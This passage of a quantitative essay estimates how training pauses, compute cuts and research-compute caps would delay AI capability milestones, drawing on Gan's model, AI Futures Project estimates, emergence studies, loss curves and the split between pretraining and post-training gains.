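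The formula matches a result in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a paper on slowing AI development. In the paper's model, the speed of progress is a productivity term that depends on the AI's current ability, multiplied by research compute raised to a power ε. Research capacity therefore grows at ε times the growth rate of compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that ε is 0.5, so capacity doubles every twelve months, as in the example above.

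Gan also assumes that AI makes research ten times as productive over the period the model covers, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. This doesn't change the delay, because productivity depends only on ability. It is therefore the same on both paths at each level of ability, and it cancels for the same reason the capability curve does in the basic formula.

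At full speed, that period lasts 18 months. A 12-month halt at the start would delay its end by only 5.2 months. But abilities due just as the halt began would still arrive a year late, and Gan points out that a rival could overtake the lab at that stage. A forecast of only the final milestone would not show this earlier, longer delay.

A developer makes up less of the lost time when its capacity grows more slowly. If ε is still 0.5 but research compute grows 2.9-fold a year (the estimate used earlier for a developer's whole stock), capacity grows only 1.7-fold a year. A 12-month halt then delays a milestone that was due 24 months after the halt began by 4.9 months, instead of 3.9.

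A developer can also choose not to catch up. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to keep its planned pace. It could use the rest for safety research or customers, and every milestone would stay a year late.

### A postponed training run

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

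Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project's modeling gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, assuming Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The two assessments are compatible because they concern different milestones. Suppose the developer in the running example postpones a 105-day training run by six weeks. Its algorithms are 13% more efficient by then, so the run reaches the planned level of ability in about 93 days and finishes 30 days late. If the developer has also gained 20% more chips, as fivefold yearly growth implies, the run takes 77 days and finishes two weeks late. Later models can be even closer to their original dates, because the final training run uses only about a tenth of research and development compute,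 and later models depend mostly on research and chip deliveries, which continued during the postponement.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the baseline has no large run in those weeks, and there is little or no shortfall. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, noted that Anthropic is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. This would lengthen the delay, since the two-to-three-day estimate assumes that research continues.

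OpenAI has also paused training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the two-week pause in August, after the Hugging Face hack. Even if all research had stopped during the pause, the formula would give a delay of only about seven days for a milestone due a year later. If research continued, the delay would be shorter.

An overhang is held-back progress that a developer could release quickly. One kind consists of methods that the developer has discovered but not yet used in a large run. Larsen and colleagues warn that a limit on pretraining alone would build up this kind of overhang. If the limit ended, a company could quickly return to something close to its original trend. While the limit lasted, others could steal the unused methods or learn of them through leaks.

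OpenAI's recent loss curve may show such a release, if the forum user gw is right that it reflects a two-year backlog. But nobody knows what the loss would have been without the two bad years.

### A cap on research compute

A government or a company can also leave the chips in place and limit the share used for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on this share, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By "intelligence explosion" they mean the very fast progress that could follow once AI does most AI research. Their cap covers experiments, data generation, training, and the AI systems that help with these.

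Gan's model can check whether a year is plausible. If a lasting cap divides research speed by M, a milestone that was due τ years after the cap began arrives late by:

D = (1/γ) × ln(1 + M × (e^(γτ) − 1)) − τ

The example company in Larsen and Dean's proposal uses 64% of its compute for capabilities. Cutting that share to 15% reduces the compute for capabilities by a factor of 4.3. With ε at 0.5, research speed falls by the square root of that, a factor of 2.1. If capacity doubles yearly, a milestone due in one year arrives 7 months late and one due in two years arrives 10 months late. The delay never exceeds 12.6 months. Gan chose those growth assumptions for illustration, so this is only a rough check, but the result is close to a year.

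The delay levels off because compute keeps growing under the cap, so the cap is similar to a one-off cut. If the company later lifts the cap, it catches up. In the same example, a milestone due two years after the cap begins arrives only 2 months late if the company lifts the cap after one year, compared with 10 months late if the cap stays.

The same model helps explain why the AI Futures Project's two estimates, a few days and a year, are so far apart. The table applies it to a milestone due one year after each restriction begins. The first row assumes the developer leaves idle the share of its compute allocated to the training run.

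| Restriction | Research speed lost while it lasts | Duration | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final training run (10% of R&D compute) | 5% | 6 weeks | 1 day |
| Capabilities compute cut from 64% to 15% | 52% | 6 weeks | 11 days |
| Full halt | 100% | 6 weeks | 21 days |
| Capabilities compute cut from 64% to 15% | 52% | Lasting | 7 months |

Applying the restriction to all research compute raises the delay from one day to eleven. Keeping it in place raises the delay to seven months. The one-day delay in the first row is somewhat shorter than the AI Futures Project's two to three days. This may be because the calculation treats all research compute alike, whereas a final training run also produces the model that helps with later research.

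Even a mild restriction has a larger effect if it applies to every model. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout takeoff, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. The delay exceeds 14 days because researchers get each model late, which also slows work on its successors. It is still only about a month because researchers use the previous model while they wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

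### Ability does not fall when compute does

The calculations for pauses assume that losing compute slows a developer's progress, whereas the basic formula puts a developer that loses nine tenths of its compute one OOM behind immediately. The formula is correct for a new model trained from scratch. But the developer still has the weights of its existing model (the numbers that training produced), so its best model is as capable as it was before the cut, and the developer can continue training it.

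The problem is worse in models of AI takeoff that define effective compute as all the training compute a developer has ever used, multiplied by the efficiency of today's algorithms. That compute is an accumulated total (a stock), but a cut reduces the FLOP the developer can use each year (a flow). Neither of the two obvious ways to put a tenfold cut into such a model works.

Dividing the compute stock by ten overstates the slowdown, because ability then drops by an order of magnitude overnight, as though the developer had deleted its model. If the forecaster instead keeps the stock and slows its growth, ability seems barely affected. This understates the slowdown, because the forecasting model multiplies every past FLOP by later algorithmic improvements, as though a method invented in 2027 could upgrade a training run that finished in 2025.

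The repair is to apply each year's algorithms only to the compute spent that year:

effective compute gained per year = training FLOP per year × current algorithmic efficiency

The growth rate is the right-hand side divided by the effective compute accumulated so far. When training FLOP fall tenfold, so does the growth rate, but the accumulated total stays where it was. The growth rate then partly recovers, because algorithms keep improving while the total rises only slowly.

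For the one-off tenfold cut in the running example, correcting the basic formula matters mainly for milestones that were due soon. If training compute immediately resumes growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a milestone due on the day of the cut isn't delayed at all. One due a month later is delayed by 4.6 months, one due three months later by 7.5 months, and one due a year later by 9.9 months. The basic formula gives a delay of 10.2 months for all four.

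The effect is much larger if compute stays low. Forecasters added this repair to the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and simulated two developers at the same level of ability. One had its compute and staff frozen at their current level, and the other had its research and training compute cut to a tenth and then frozen. In the median simulation, the second developer took about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. When the cut came two years before AI fully automates coding, the median was about five times. If the slowdown is six-fold, progress that takes six months on a frozen supply of chips would take three years on a tenth of that supply.

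A formula approximates these simulations, using the exponents from the equation for finding better algorithms:

slowdown = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

Here λ measures how strongly research speed responds to research compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, progress is 5.6 times slower. When β is zero, the slowdown comes only from lost research speed and equals 10^λ, or about 3.2. When β is positive, progress slows further because a developer with less training compute needs better algorithms to reach the same ability, and those are harder to find. As β grows, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten.

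The repaired model still treats AI progress as one continuous training run. Real developers sometimes start from scratch, for example to change a model's architecture, and a fresh start takes much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat greater than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the current speed of algorithmic progress, which researchers disagree about.

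### When catch-up fails

The formula for a full halt assumes that research capacity keeps growing during the halt. Gan lists this among the paper's limitations, since compute in the model grows at the same rate regardless of the rules. But a credit squeeze stops research partly by stopping chip purchases, which leaves less compute for catching up afterward.

If capacity grows at half its usual rate during a 12-month halt, a milestone due two years after the halt began slips by 7.7 months, compared with 3.9 months if capacity grows at its usual rate. The delay never falls below six months, however distant the milestone, because the developer never recovers the half-year of growth it missed. If capacity doesn't grow at all during the halt, every milestone is 12 months late. The delay could be even longer if the developer cancels a data center, since a replacement takes one to two years to build.

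Investors may not return when the halt ends. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues against pausing because AI progress depends on investment momentum, which would be hard to restart. After a pause, progress would rely on slow improvements in chips. If research compute then grew only 30% a year, because chips improved while spending stayed flat, a 12-month halt would delay a milestone that had been three years away by 3.9 years. More distant milestones would be delayed even longer, whereas with catch-up they would be delayed less. wolajacy's prediction about investment is a guess, but the length of the delay depends heavily on whether it is right.

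felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, expects the opposite. During a pause, chips get cheaper and researchers find better algorithms, so a given sum buys a more capable model when the pause ends. This raises the expected return on large training runs and attracts more money. Even so, felipecalerof doesn't expect capabilities to return all the way to the old path. The argument is more convincing for a pause ordered by a government than for one caused by a lack of credit, where investors have already decided that the returns are too low or too risky.

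A halt may also lead staff to leave. AI Impacts notes that progress helps a lab attract talented people and keeps its researchers from quitting. If departures reduce a developer's research capacity by a fifth, and capacity then doubles every year from that lower level, later milestones eventually slip by about four months. That delay would be longer than a 1.5-month halt itself.

Some learning also has to happen in order. Under the formula, which counts only the total amount of research, a month of work at twice the capacity replaces two months of earlier work. AI Impacts points out that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. A developer that skipped the smaller run can buy enough chips for the larger one, but it won't know which methods fail at that scale, and finding out may use up some of the time it hoped to recover.

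## Milestones that arrive at a threshold

The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index rise gradually, so a developer can measure how close it is to a milestone stated in either. But some abilities, which researchers call emergent, are missing from every model up to a certain point and present in the models after it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a definition by Du and colleagues, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

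The basic formula still applies to a threshold of this kind, because its derivation assumed only that a milestone requires a fixed amount of effective compute. That can be true whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually. In the running example, a one-off tenfold cut still delays the milestone by 0.85 years, or somewhat less if it was due within months.

There is some evidence that the requirement is roughly fixed. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied small models that had to recall and continue sequences from earlier in their input. Most model sizes acquired each ability at nearly the same pretraining loss. In one test, however, the smallest model acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

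### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Under slower growth, the delay depends on how much more training compute is needed to reach the threshold, and nobody knows that amount for an ability that no model has yet shown. The table assumes the slowdown described earlier, in which training compute doubles each year instead of growing fivefold.

| Distance to the threshold (OOMs) | Wait on the baseline path (years) | Wait under slower growth (years) | Delay (years) |
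|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 2.6 |

If the three distances seem equally likely, the expected delay is 1.4 years. This equals the delay at the average distance of 3.3 OOMs, because the delay is proportional to the distance. Uncertainty about the distance, unlike uncertainty about the growth rate, therefore doesn't raise the expected delay, but it leaves a wide range of possible delays.

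The estimate should change as time passes without the ability appearing. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 6 OOMs away, so the expected distance is 3 OOMs. The developer then gains 2 OOMs and still lacks the ability. The threshold is now equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 4 OOMs away, so the expected distance is 2 OOMs. A gain of 2 OOMs has therefore reduced the expected distance by only 1.

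A compute cut can also go unnoticed for a long time. A developer far short of the threshold scores zero on a test of the ability with or without the cut, so the test shows no difference until the ability would have appeared without the cut. A combined index such as Epoch AI's would show the effect of the cut, but not how far the developer still is from a particular ability.

### Sharpness that comes from scoring

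Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps are real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes both sides. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that performance improves abruptly once a model is large enough to learn a particular concept. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps appeared only because pass-or-fail scoring hid steady improvement.

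For example, a test might require a ten-digit answer and give no credit for nine correct digits. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 70% per digit it scores 3%, at 80% it scores 11%, and at 90% it scores 35%. Someone who looks only at the final score would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though accuracy per digit improved all along.

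METR's time horizon also relies on pass-or-fail scoring. Kwa and colleagues converted every graded result into a success or a failure. On seven long research engineering tasks, a model succeeded only if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so getting most of the way there counted the same as doing nothing.

Whether such a threshold matters depends on the milestone. If a customer needs all ten digits, a model that gets only nine right is useless to them, so they see a real jump when it gets the tenth. But a forecaster can still use the accuracy per digit to estimate how far the model is from getting all ten right.

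Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried to predict benchmark scores directly from training compute. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, all trained in much the same way, and fitted this curve to each of twelve benchmarks:

-ln(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, each OOM halves the left-hand side. A model that starts at 0.03% would then score 2%, 14%, 37%, 61% and 78% after one to five more OOMs. Although the law is smooth, on a test of 100 questions the ability would seem to appear between 2% and 14%.

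For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit, the predictions were off by only 2 percentage points on average, though the error reached 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems. But 6.7 times is only 0.83 OOMs, or about eight months of growth in the running example. Krajewski and colleagues also left out of the fit every model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore be used to estimate how soon an ability that has begun to emerge will become reliable, but not when an ability will first appear.

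Other tasks improve much less predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on the experimental setup. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, and the two groups' questions had different numbers of answer choices.

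The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues controlled how they trained their models and chose twelve popular benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues used an existing, broad collection of tasks without selecting among them. A developer with its own series of similar models can probably forecast some abilities that outsiders can't.

### Sharpness that comes from learning

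Finer scoring does not remove every jump. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly couldn't. The groups remained when the researchers replaced pass-or-fail accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

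When researchers varied the number of layers, the first successful models had three. Beyond that minimum, the share of successful models rose gradually with size. A developer that trains one model at each size could easily see a sudden jump or no jump, depending on luck.

The same pattern appeared in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhao and colleagues reset its last layers to random values 80 times and trained each resulting copy further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions in the mixture, most copies failed even to answer in the required format. At 10% they split into a group that used the format and a group that didn't, and above 20% all of them used it. A model three times as large used it consistently at 10%.

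*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a likely cause of sudden capability gains in models of 14 to 410 million parameters. A model suddenly gains an ability when it learns where in its input to look for the information the task needs, and the timing is partly random.

If this also holds for the largest models, a threshold is a range over which the chance of success rises. If a training run within that range has a 50% chance of producing the ability, a developer that makes one such run every six months would wait six months longer on average than if success were certain. Having less compute lowers each run's chance of success and may also reduce the number of runs. The evidence comes from models far smaller than frontier models, though, which nobody can afford to train 80 times.

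Partial success gives little warning of this kind of jump. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny models with the same settings but different seeds, and recorded when each learned to continue a pattern it had seen earlier in its input. All showed slight ability beforehand, but when that appeared was unrelated to when the full ability arrived (a correlation of -0.03). Training loss revealed the jump only about 50 training steps ahead, when it was already under way.

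Looking inside the models worked much better. Each model first developed a component that attends to the previous token, and when this component appeared predicted almost perfectly when the full ability would appear, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training so far. Across 80 runs with varied settings, the component typically appeared 84% of the way to the ability, which is a warning of 0.07 OOMs of compute. If the same fraction held between successive frontier models, which nobody has tested, the warning would be about three weeks of growth in the running example.

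The method also requires knowing which component to look for. When Howe designed a task in which the component was useful on its own, the component formed in all ten models that could never acquire the full ability. Also checking for a second sign removed these false alarms, but nobody has a comparable list of signs for an ability such as running a research project.

The order in which abilities arrive may be easier to predict than the dates. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that tasks emerged in much the same order in models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, even when the models came from different families and had trained on different data. A forecaster who knows that one ability usually precedes another can at least treat the arrival of the first as evidence that the second is closer.

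### Tasks with many steps

A small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99^100, or 37%, of its attempts. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90%. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

How sudden this is in calendar time depends on how fast the error rate falls. If the time horizon grows 2.8-fold per OOM entirely because the model makes fewer mistakes per step, each OOM also divides the error rate by 2.8. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% then takes 2.2 OOMs, which is 1.9 years in the running example and 2.9 years under slower growth. Raising the success rate on the whole task from 10% to 90% takes 3 OOMs.

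That climb takes 3 OOMs for a task of any length, so adding steps does not make the threshold sharper. The climb begins 2.2 OOMs later for a task of 1,000 steps than for one of 100, so the slowdown delays the longer task by about one year more.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a model in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. This gives the agent's success rate a half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and an eighth on three-hour tasks.

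A constant failure rate fits the data imperfectly. It implies that a model's horizon at 80% success is 3.1 times shorter than at 50%, but Kwa and colleagues measured a factor of four to six. It also implies that a model should succeed 87% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, but the measured rate is closer to 80%. One reason is that tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so a model fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes task length as something like the number of actions a task requires. He adds that this is hard to pin down, and mentions a code-breaking task that requires expertise more than a long series of actions.

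Sinha and colleagues tested chained steps more directly in 2025. They gave models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so they only had to carry out many simple steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes when their context included their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer largely did.

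A model can also recover from its mistakes. One that is 99% accurate per step but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors does as well as one that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures came from repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later reasoning model. Better recovery can therefore lengthen the tasks a model completes much faster than the fall in its error rate would suggest. Recovery can also improve through better training methods rather than more compute, in which case the factor of 2.8 per OOM understates progress.

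Very reliable performance is much further off. If the half-life held exactly, a model's horizon at 99% success would be 69 times shorter than at 50%. Raising the 99% horizon to the same task length would take another 4.1 OOMs, and the slowdown would delay that milestone by another 1.8 years. These figures are extrapolations, because Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

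### Model releases as steps

Even a gradual improvement reaches users in jumps, because developers release separate models. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and a shortfall sets its work back by two months. An ability that would have been ready more than two months before a release is still included in it, so users see no delay. An ability that would have been ready in the last two months misses that release and reaches users six months later. This happens a third of the time, so the average delay is two months, even though each ability is delayed by either six months or not at all.

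The one-off tenfold cut, which sets the developer back by 10.2 months, would delay an ability by six months in 30% of cases and by a year in the rest. These figures assume that the developer keeps to its release dates. If it instead holds a model back until the ability is ready, a two-month setback delays the ability by at most two months.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September, according to 机器之心. Because these releases were only one or two months apart, their timing adds little uncertainty to an estimate of a one-year delay.

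For an ability that depends on pretraining, though, the gaps can be much longer than those between releases. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, all with a pretraining loss of 0.279. Their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index still rose from 130 to 140.5. An ability that needed better reinforcement learning could have arrived in those eight months, but not one that needed a lower loss.

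A milestone should also specify whether the model that reaches it must be released. In September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its index, higher than the 179.4 scored by Fable 5.2, its strongest released model that year. The internal date is the relevant one for predicting when AI will speed up a company's own research.

### Late or never

A shortfall can also leave a threshold permanently out of reach. But as long as effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate, the developer still reaches every threshold, only later. In the running example, if training compute stops growing but algorithms still improve threefold a year, the developer reaches a threshold 3 OOMs away after 6.3 years instead of 2.6.

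The outcome is very different if algorithmic progress depends on research compute and research compute has also stopped growing. With the earlier equation for finding better algorithms and β = 1, the developer needs 8 years to gain 1 OOM, 90 years to gain 2 and about 900 to gain 3. No threshold is impossible to reach, but one that is 3 OOMs away would take longer than any period worth forecasting. Misplacing a threshold by 1 OOM changes the delay from the milder slowdown by only five months, but here it can change the wait from 8 years to 90.

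An average delay is useless in such a case because the most distant thresholds dominate it, so it is better to give the probability that the ability arrives by a certain date. Suppose again that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6 OOMs away. On the baseline path, the developer is certain to reach it within 5.1 years. If all compute stays flat, the developer gains about 1.4 OOMs in twenty years, so it has a 23% chance of reaching the threshold by then. The calculation treats compute as the only input to research, so better staff, AI researchers or ideas from rivals would raise that figure.

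### Whether loss can locate an ability in advance

OpenAI's loss record has revived the question of whether anyone can predict where a threshold lies. Pachocki believes that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI. According to 机器之心, he argues for tracking loss partly because it can give early warning of emergent abilities that no test has yet detected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

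*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work showing that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities if their pretraining data are the same, even when those abilities are hard to predict. If so, a large fall in loss would be good evidence that new abilities are coming, but it wouldn't show which ones. The paper also found it hard to extrapolate from small models. The researchers had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each model size to get an accurate scaling law, and they could not estimate one reliably with 16. Even with 256, small errors grew when they extended the curve.

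Reinforcement learning weakens the link further, as Kaplan argued in reply to Pachocki. OpenAI's o1 had a loss of 0.904 and scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index, while GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. If an ability appears at an index score of 140, o1 has it and GPT-4.5 doesn't, which is the opposite of what one would expect from their losses.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how fast the link between pretraining loss and capability shifts in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So later models reach a given ability at a higher loss, with less pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

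Suppose a forecaster somehow knew that an ability would appear at a loss of 0.68 on OpenAI's test data. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, reaching 0.68 would take 1.5 more OOMs of pretraining compute if the floor of the loss curve is 0.40, and 4.3 more if it is 0.60. The slowdown would delay the ability by 0.6 years in the first case and 1.9 years in the second, though using the same exponent for both floors exaggerates the difference. If the floor is 0.70, no amount of pretraining compute will bring the loss down to 0.68, so the ability could only come from reinforcement learning.

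## Tasks that depend unequally on training compute

Effective compute measures all of a developer's progress on one scale. That works for a broad average of ability, but developers improve some abilities mainly by training larger models and others mainly through different methods, especially reinforcement learning. The same shortfall therefore delays some milestones much longer than others.

### A separate delay for each task

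Let ability on task i rise by a_i for each OOM of training compute, and by r_i a year from everything else, such as reinforcement learning, better data, longer reasoning and better tools. If training compute grows by g OOMs a year, ability on the task grows by a_i·g + r_i a year. A developer that loses k OOMs of training compute loses a_i·k of ability, and the delay is the time it needs to win that back:

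delay on task i = a_i·k / (a_i·g + r_i)

Suppose a developer loses one OOM of training compute (k = 1), and its compute then resumes growing fivefold a year (g = 0.7). Suppose also that each OOM adds one unit of ability at both programming and judging research proposals (a = 1). Reinforcement learning helps a lot with programming because a computer can check whether a program works. Everything other than training compute therefore adds 2.0 units a year to programming ability. Nobody can check a judgment about a proposal so quickly, so the other improvements add only 0.3 units a year to that ability. The cut delays programming by 1 / (0.7 + 2.0) = 0.37 years, or about four and a half months, and judging proposals by 1 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 1.0 year.

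These values are illustrative. The running example lies between them, with r equal to 0.48 for every task, because it assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and help all tasks equally.

| Progress from other sources, r (units a year) | Delay if compute growth resumes after the cut (years) | Delay if compute stays flat after the cut, milestone due at once (years) | Delay from the slowdown without a cut, milestone due in 2 years (years) |
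|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (judging proposals) | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.48 (running example) | 0.85 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 (programming) | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If compute growth resumes, the cut delays AI's ability to judge proposals 2.7 times as long as its ability to program. If compute stays flat, the ratio is 6.7, because the other sources of progress then have to make up the whole loss.

The formula can also be written in a way that is easier to use when tests have different units:

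delay on task i = (k / g) × share of the task's progress that comes from growing training compute

Here k / g is 1.43 years, the time the hardware takes to recover. Growing compute accounts for 70% of the progress in judging proposals and 26% of the progress in programming, so the delays are again 1.0 and 0.37 years. To estimate the delay from a one-off cut, a forecaster needs to know what share of the improvement on a task depends on compute, but not how fast performance is improving.

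### How much progress comes from outside pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so OpenAI's work on o3 after pretraining added about 22 points. Better pretraining alone put GPT-4.5 only 10 points above GPT-4o.

OpenAI's loss curve is flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and thezvi concludes from this that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

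This is good evidence that r was large in those years, but it is not evidence that a was small, because OpenAI applied its reinforcement learning to base models about as good as GPT-4. A developer with a tenth of the compute would have had to start from a weaker model.

Anthropic's models show a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. According to figures in 机器之心, the loss fell by 0.002 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the capability score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the score rose by 4.8 points. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. So a forecaster who works out a developer's loss after a compute cut has a rough minimum for the next model's capabilities, but still has to estimate how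 much post-training will add.

Ivanov estimated the size of that addition using 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a linear equation to predict a model's Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The results were similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material, which weakens the objection that a loss measured on code, like OpenAI's, mostly reflects a recent focus on programming.

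On these figures, better pretraining supplied the remaining 6.4 points a year. If effective compute in pretraining grew by 1.18 OOMs a year, as in the running example, each OOM added 5.4 points. Losing one OOM would delay a milestone on the index by 5.4 / 13.3 = 0.41 years, or five months instead of ten. Ivanov's confidence interval gives a range of two and a half to six and a half months.

Some tasks probably gain much less from post-training. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length does little for tasks that must be done without such reasoning, so a shortfall should delay progress on them longer than it delays the index as a whole.

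### Reinforcement learning and inference also need compute

The short delay for programming depends on the formula's implicit assumption that a shortfall in compute would not affect r, as if a developer with only a tenth of its chips could continue reinforcement learning unchanged. Ivanov's estimate has the same weakness, because the release date in his equation captures everything that changed over time, including any growth in the compute that developers used for reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that the size of a single training run is now a poor guide to ability, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

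*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay by Toby Ord, argues that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. Ord starts from METR's finding that o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. He guesses that one attempt at such a task produces about a million tokens of output. If the model is then trained only on whether the attempt succeeded, it gets at most one bit of information from those million tokens, whereas in pretraining it can learn something from every token it predicts. Ord puts the difference at around a factor of a million.

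The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. If token use grows in proportion to task length, one attempt at a month-long project takes over 100 million tokens and yields at most one bit of information. The time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year. To keep training its model on the same number of tasks at the edge of its ability, a developer would then need ten times as many tokens each year, while its training compute grows only fivefold.

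However, information per token is an imperfect measure of value. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is how people happen to phrase things, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about phrasing. Developers can also reward partial progress, or train on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over to long ones.

Capability scores don't yet show the gains from reinforcement learning running out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% from October of that year. Both accelerations came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. OpenAI's faster pace then held steady, as nostalgebraist observes. This is compatible with Ord's argument, because outsiders don't know how much more compute OpenAI had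 to use to keep that pace.

The acceleration itself is also in some doubt. According to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, the two measures might share an artifact, because people choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind. A test released just as models begin to succeed at it will tend to show fast progress. The same piece compares the index to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as a step from 85 to 100. This is a reason to distrust small differences between estimates of a and r, but it can hardly explain why o3 is so much better than GPT-4o.

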